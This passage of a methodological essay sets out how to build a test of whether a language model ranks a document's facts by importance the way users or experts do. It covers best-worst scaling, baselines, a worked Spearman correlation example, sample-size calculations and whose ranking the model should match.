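| Pyramid method | Several summary writers, by what they include | Summary content units | No |
| TREC definition questions | One assessor, or about ten voters | Nuggets | No |
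| AutoNuggetizer and VITAL | A language model | Nuggets and claims | No, its labels are the standard |
| K-QA and HealthBench | Physicians | Statements and criteria | No |
| Trienes and colleagues | 18 experts | Questions that many texts answer | Yes, both stated and observed |
| PropAlign | Five summary writers | Clauses | Partly, through unranked lists |
| CRUCIBLE | TREC assessors, with equal weights | Questions a report should answer | No |

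The Pyramid method and PropAlign show how to infer weights from what people include, and TREC's experiments show how to pool several people's votes. In K-QA, experts judge on behalf of a reader who knows less than they do. AutoNuggetizer automatically matches answers to a list, and CRUCIBLE's scores are a reason to keep that list secret. Only Trienes and colleagues compared both stated and observed importance with human ratings, but they ranked kinds of information, not the facts in a particular text.

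None of the seven had users and experts weigh the same facts separately, so none can show which group a model resembles more. Even comparisons between a model and one person on a shared list are rare. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o and a medical student each labeled the same 293 statements as must-have or nice-to-have. They agreed on 80.9% (kappa = 0.55). But the statements came from only seven questions, and one student can't represent either patients or physicians.

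### Readers, purpose and facts

The test should start with a sentence that names the readers and their purpose, such as "households on Mill Street, deciding what to do this week." Users, experts and the model should all get this sentence word for word. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe measured how closely a model's choice of important sentences matched its own choice on a second try. Rewording the instruction preserved 91% of that agreement. Changing the goal, from picking important sentences to predicting what a reader would highlight, preserved only 39%. (Some of that drop may be poorer performance, since the model also matched real readers less well with the new goal.)

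The users should be people who actually have the stated purpose. The experts should judge what those users need to know rather than what they themselves would want to know, so that the two groups differ in knowledge but not in purpose.

Each document then needs a fixed list of about 20 facts. They should all be true, so that nobody marks a fact down because they doubt it. They should also be about equally long, because a long fact gives people more reasons to choose it. Each fact should make one point. A model can draft the list for people to edit, as in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), but it shouldn't be a model that the test will score.

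### Ways to ask for importance

People can rate each fact's importance from 1 to 5, rank all the facts, divide 100 points among them, or pick the more important of two. In best-worst scaling, they see a few facts at a time and pick the most and least important.

*An empirical test of six stated importance measures* (Chrzan and Golovashkina, 2006) compared six methods of measuring importance in a study of 1,284 restaurant customers. Each customer used two of the methods to weigh ten aspects of a meal out, such as taste and price. To check the weights, the researchers multiplied each one by the customer's rating of a particular restaurant on that aspect, added up the results and correlated the totals with overall satisfaction. The table shows four of the methods.

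| | Median time | Gave all ten the same weight | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 38 seconds | 7.7% | 0.30 |
| 100 points to divide | 88.5 seconds | 7.9% | 0.60 |
| Sorting into groups of fixed size | 75 seconds | not possible | 0.61 |
| Best-worst choices | 171 seconds | none | 0.62 |

Ratings were quick, but using them as weights predicted satisfaction less well than using no weights. Correcting for how people use the scale raised the correlation to 0.48, still the lowest. Best-worst choices also separated the important aspects from the unimportant ones most clearly. The format mattered much less for group averages. The average weights from any two methods correlated at 0.87 or higher, and all six methods put taste first. Ratings may therefore be good enough for averages over hundreds of people, but an importance test will usually have far fewer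 people.

Best-worst scaling typically uses sets of four. Picking the best and worst settles five of the six possible pairs, as *You are an expert annotator* (2024) explains, and leaves open only the order of the middle two. About 1.5 to 2 sets per item are enough for reliable results. An item's score is

$$s = \frac{\text{times chosen as best} - \text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

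If a fact appears eight times and gets five votes for most important and one for least important, it scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. For the same number of judgments, best-worst choices were significantly more reliable than ratings, especially with five or fewer judgments per term.

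Best-worst choices only compare facts with each other, so some fact will rank first even if a notice contains nothing a reader needs. Raters could also answer a yes-or-no question about each fact, such as whether a summary would be unacceptable without it.

The evidence for models is mixed. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models score political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement is. The models tended to repeat the same few numbers, and pairwise choices worked better. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, worked better still. For example, a model that gives a 60% chance to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 8 gets 6.8. The human scores came from pairwise choices, which may have favored the pairwise method.

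*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), which covers emotional reactions to news, also found that pairwise choices did somewhat better. Five models' combined pairwise choices matched people's ordering of pairs of items 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

### Party manifestos and expert surveys

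In *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, Benoit and Laver tested the formats on importance itself, and pairwise choices did worst. They gave 246 party manifestos from 21 countries to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked how important six issues, including immigration and the environment, were to each party. They then compared the answers with surveys of experts on each country's politics.

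| How Gemini gave its answers | Average correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| A separate score for each issue | 0.43 |
| A full ranking | 0.45 |
| A budget to divide among the issues | 0.48 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.27 |

Benoit and Laver suspect that near ties hurt the pairwise method, which treats an issue with 20% of the weight beating one with 19% the same as 40% beating 1%. Letting the model declare a tie, or asking about each pair several times, might have helped. Separate scores produced too many ties. More than half of the sets gave three or more issues the same number, compared with only 21% of the budgets.

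The experts had scored each issue separately, with no budget. When Benoit and Laver rescaled the experts' scores to add up to 1, the correlation with Gemini's budgets rose to 0.63. This suggests that people and models should answer in the same format, but the figure needs checking. It covers only the 72 manifestos for which experts had scored all six issues, so both the sample and the scale changed. The paper also reports exactly the same correlation for each issue when comparing the experts with human coders who had labeled the manifestos' sentences, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

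The experts and Gemini also worked from different evidence. The experts answered survey questions about the parties in general, while Gemini was instructed to use only the manifesto. It seems to have done so, since it always gave zero importance to a seventh issue, defense against asteroids, that Benoit and Laver had added as a check. Both Gemini and the human coders gave economic and social policy more weight than the experts did. Manifestos may give these subjects more space than the parties' real priorities justify. If so, a low correlation with the experts doesn't mean that Gemini misread the manifestos.

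An importance test can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same document. For people, the safest format seems to be choosing the most and least important facts from small sets. The model should answer the same sets in shuffled order. Asking it to also divide a fixed number of points among the facts would show whether its ranking depends on the format.

### The model's choices and the baselines

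Researchers can measure observed importance by asking the model to write summaries for the same reader at several word limits. A fact's score is the share of summaries that include it, so with four limits and five attempts at each, a fact that appears in 15 of the 20 summaries scores 0.75. The summarization prompt must name the reader, which Trienes and colleagues did not do in theirs.

The length limits also have to be tight enough to make the model leave facts out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan excluded their 1,000-word limit from this part of their analysis because every model wrote more with that limit than with none. A judge model can check which facts each summary contains, if people verify a sample of its judgments. In the same study, the judge's agreement with two annotators on whether an answer raised a given argument was 0.90 and 0.89 (kappa), compared with 0.85 between the annotators.

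Some users and experts should write summaries within the same limits as the model. Louviere and Islam (2008), in *A comparison of importance weights and willingness-to-pay measures*, found that the importance people reported agreed only partly with the importance inferred from their choices. A gap between a model's ratings and its summaries is therefore a concern only if it is larger than the same gap in people.

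Three baselines show how much of a model's score can be achieved without judging importance: ranking facts by where they first appear in the document, by how often the document repeats their main words, and at random. Ranking by position can look better than it is. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that keeping a document's first sentences captured readers' highlights at a rate 9.7 percentage points above average. The advantage fell to 0.3 points when they compared highlighted sentences with others of similar position and length.

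They also tested their own method on simulated selections that depended only on position and length. Controlling for position alone falsely showed agreement with readers in 20% to 36% of the simulations. Matching on both position and length reduced the rate to 4.5% to 7%. An importance test should include a similar check, because even facts of similar length differ in where they appear.

Two more baselines are how well a single user's ranking matches the average ranking of the other users, and how well the experts' average ranking matches the users'. If a model matches users less closely than the experts do, there is little reason to think its ranking reflects what users want.

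### A worked example

Suppose a document has six facts. Experts rank them A B C D E F, users rank them B A D E F C, and the model ranks them A C B D F E.

| Fact | Experts' rank | Users' rank | Model's rank | Squared difference from experts | Squared difference from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
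| E | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 26 |

Spearman's rho is 1 − 6 × 4/210 = 0.89 with the experts and 1 − 6 × 26/210 = 0.26 with the users. Most of the difference comes from fact C, which the model ranks second and the users rank last.

Suppose the model has room for only three facts and includes its top three, A, C and B. Each group's first choice gets 5 votes, its second gets 4, and so on down to 0. The three facts get 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 votes from the experts, which is the maximum. They get 4 + 0 + 5 = 9 votes from the users, only 1.5 more than the 7.5 that three facts chosen at random would get on average.

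If the facts appear in the document in the order B A C E D F, a baseline that ranks them by position has a rho of 0.89 with the experts, the same as the model's, and 0.60 with the users. The first three facts also earn 12 and 9 votes. On this document, the model does no better than a baseline that picks the first three facts.

The model could match users better without matching experts any less. The ranking B A D C E F, for example, would have the same rho as the model with the experts, 0.89, and a rho of 0.83 with the users. Reporting only the model's average rho of 0.57 would hide both how well it matches experts and how much better it could match users.

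### How many facts, documents and raters

Six facts are far too few for a firm conclusion. About one in three random orders would match the users at least as well as the model did. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, explain how to calculate the uncertainty. For *n* items, the 95% interval for Spearman's rho is approximately

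$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}\right)$$

The functions tanh and artanh keep the interval between −1 and 1. For ten items and a rho of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.87, so the model's priorities could be nearly the same as people's or slightly opposed to them.

The table shows how many items it takes to do better. The first two columns of figures come from Bonett and Wright, and the last comes from *Table of sample sizes required for tests* by MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

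| Rho | Items for an interval 0.3 wide | Items for an interval 0.2 wide | Items for a 90% chance of detecting any relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 149 | 334 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 246 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 129 | 21 |

Trienes and colleagues had only 10 to 21 questions to rank per field. Adding more documents would have made each question's score more precise, but it would not have added questions, because all the documents in a field shared one list.

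If each document has its own list, every new document adds facts to rank. Suppose the true correlation averages 0.5 and each document has 20 facts. The choice of facts then gives a document's measured correlation a standard deviation of about 0.19. If the true correlation also varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined standard deviation is about 0.28. For the average over 30 documents, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.28/√30, or about 0.10 either way. Sixty documents with ten facts each would give about the same precision. Ten facts can therefore be enough for each document's list, but not for a single list covering a whole field.

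Lists of this length are practical, since *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. Thirty documents from one field support conclusions only about that field, so a test that covers news and medicine needs about 30 documents from each.

The number of raters needed depends on how much they disagree. If each group's average ranking must have a reliability of 0.8, which would put the agreement ceiling at about 0.89, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number required. At the levels of disagreement Trienes and colleagues found, that is 3 raters for meetings, 5 for clinical trials, 12 for language research and 21 for astrophysics. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study of agreement between models, a group's combined highlights predicted another reader's choices better as the group grew, but the predictions stopped improving at about six readers.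 This result comes from only 15 documents.

If the budget is limited, adding raters may be better than adding items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that differences between systems look less certain once the analysis allows for variation among raters, and that collecting more responses per item is an efficient remedy. Uncertainty estimates should therefore be based on resampling both documents and raters. Resampling individual facts would exaggerate the precision, because facts from the same document are related.

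A reasonable first test might have 12 users and 12 experts judge 30 documents of 20 facts each. If every rater answered 20 best-worst sets per document at the restaurant customers' pace of 17 seconds per set, the choices would take about 68 hours in total. The test would take longer than that, because raters would also have to read the documents, and facts take longer to compare than aspects of a meal. K Health's physicians spent about 400 hours on the answers for K-QA, so a test of this size is feasible.

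### Whose ranking to match

A test can use users' or experts' rankings as its target. Users know what they plan to do with the information but can't ask for a warning about a danger they have never heard of. Experts know about such dangers but may not know the user's circumstances, and they disagree with one another, as Borgohain and Mariathas found with physicians. If users change how much weight they give a fact once someone explains its consequences, the experts' ranking is the better target for that fact. Otherwise, experts have no special authority over what users value.

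A third possibility is for the model to adapt to whoever is asking. Pichert and Anderson's homebuyers and burglars had almost unrelated rankings, so no single ranking could have served both. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe a similar aim in research on *pluralistic alignment*, which is to build AI systems that serve people with different values instead of an average person. On contested political questions, where there may be no expert ranking to match, one approach is to present the full range of reasonable views. Their results show that this isn't enough, because an answer can mention both sides and still give one more space.

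Adapting to the reader also has risks. A model that misjudges the reader's purpose may leave out what the reader needs, and one that follows the reader's wishes too closely may leave out unwelcome facts. The model can ask who the reader is, but answering takes the reader's time.

The most defensible target is for the model to include a minimum set of facts chosen by experts and rank the rest by the reader's purpose. Experts would mark the few facts whose omission could seriously harm a reader, and the model would have to include them for everyone they might affect. For example, a summary of the Mill Street notice would always include the boil-water warning for a resident, but could omit it for the contractor unless the contractor's crew will be drinking from taps on the street.

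The minimum has to be short. K-QA's physicians labeled 56% of their statements must-have, and a model that had to include that much would have little room to adapt. Limiting experts to two or three facts per document would force them to choose, as a word limit forces the model to.

To test whether a model adapts its ranking to the reader, researchers would need weights from a second group of users with a different purpose. They could then give the model each document twice, naming a different group each time. Suppose the model's ranking correlates at 0.7 with the residents' ranking when the prompt names residents, and at 0.3 when it names contractors. Naming the right reader then raises the correlation by 0.4. A model that ignored the description would show no increase, however well it matched one of the groups. Researchers should report this adaptation score alongside a separate count of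 how often the model left out a fact from the experts' minimum, because a combined score could hide a failure in either one.
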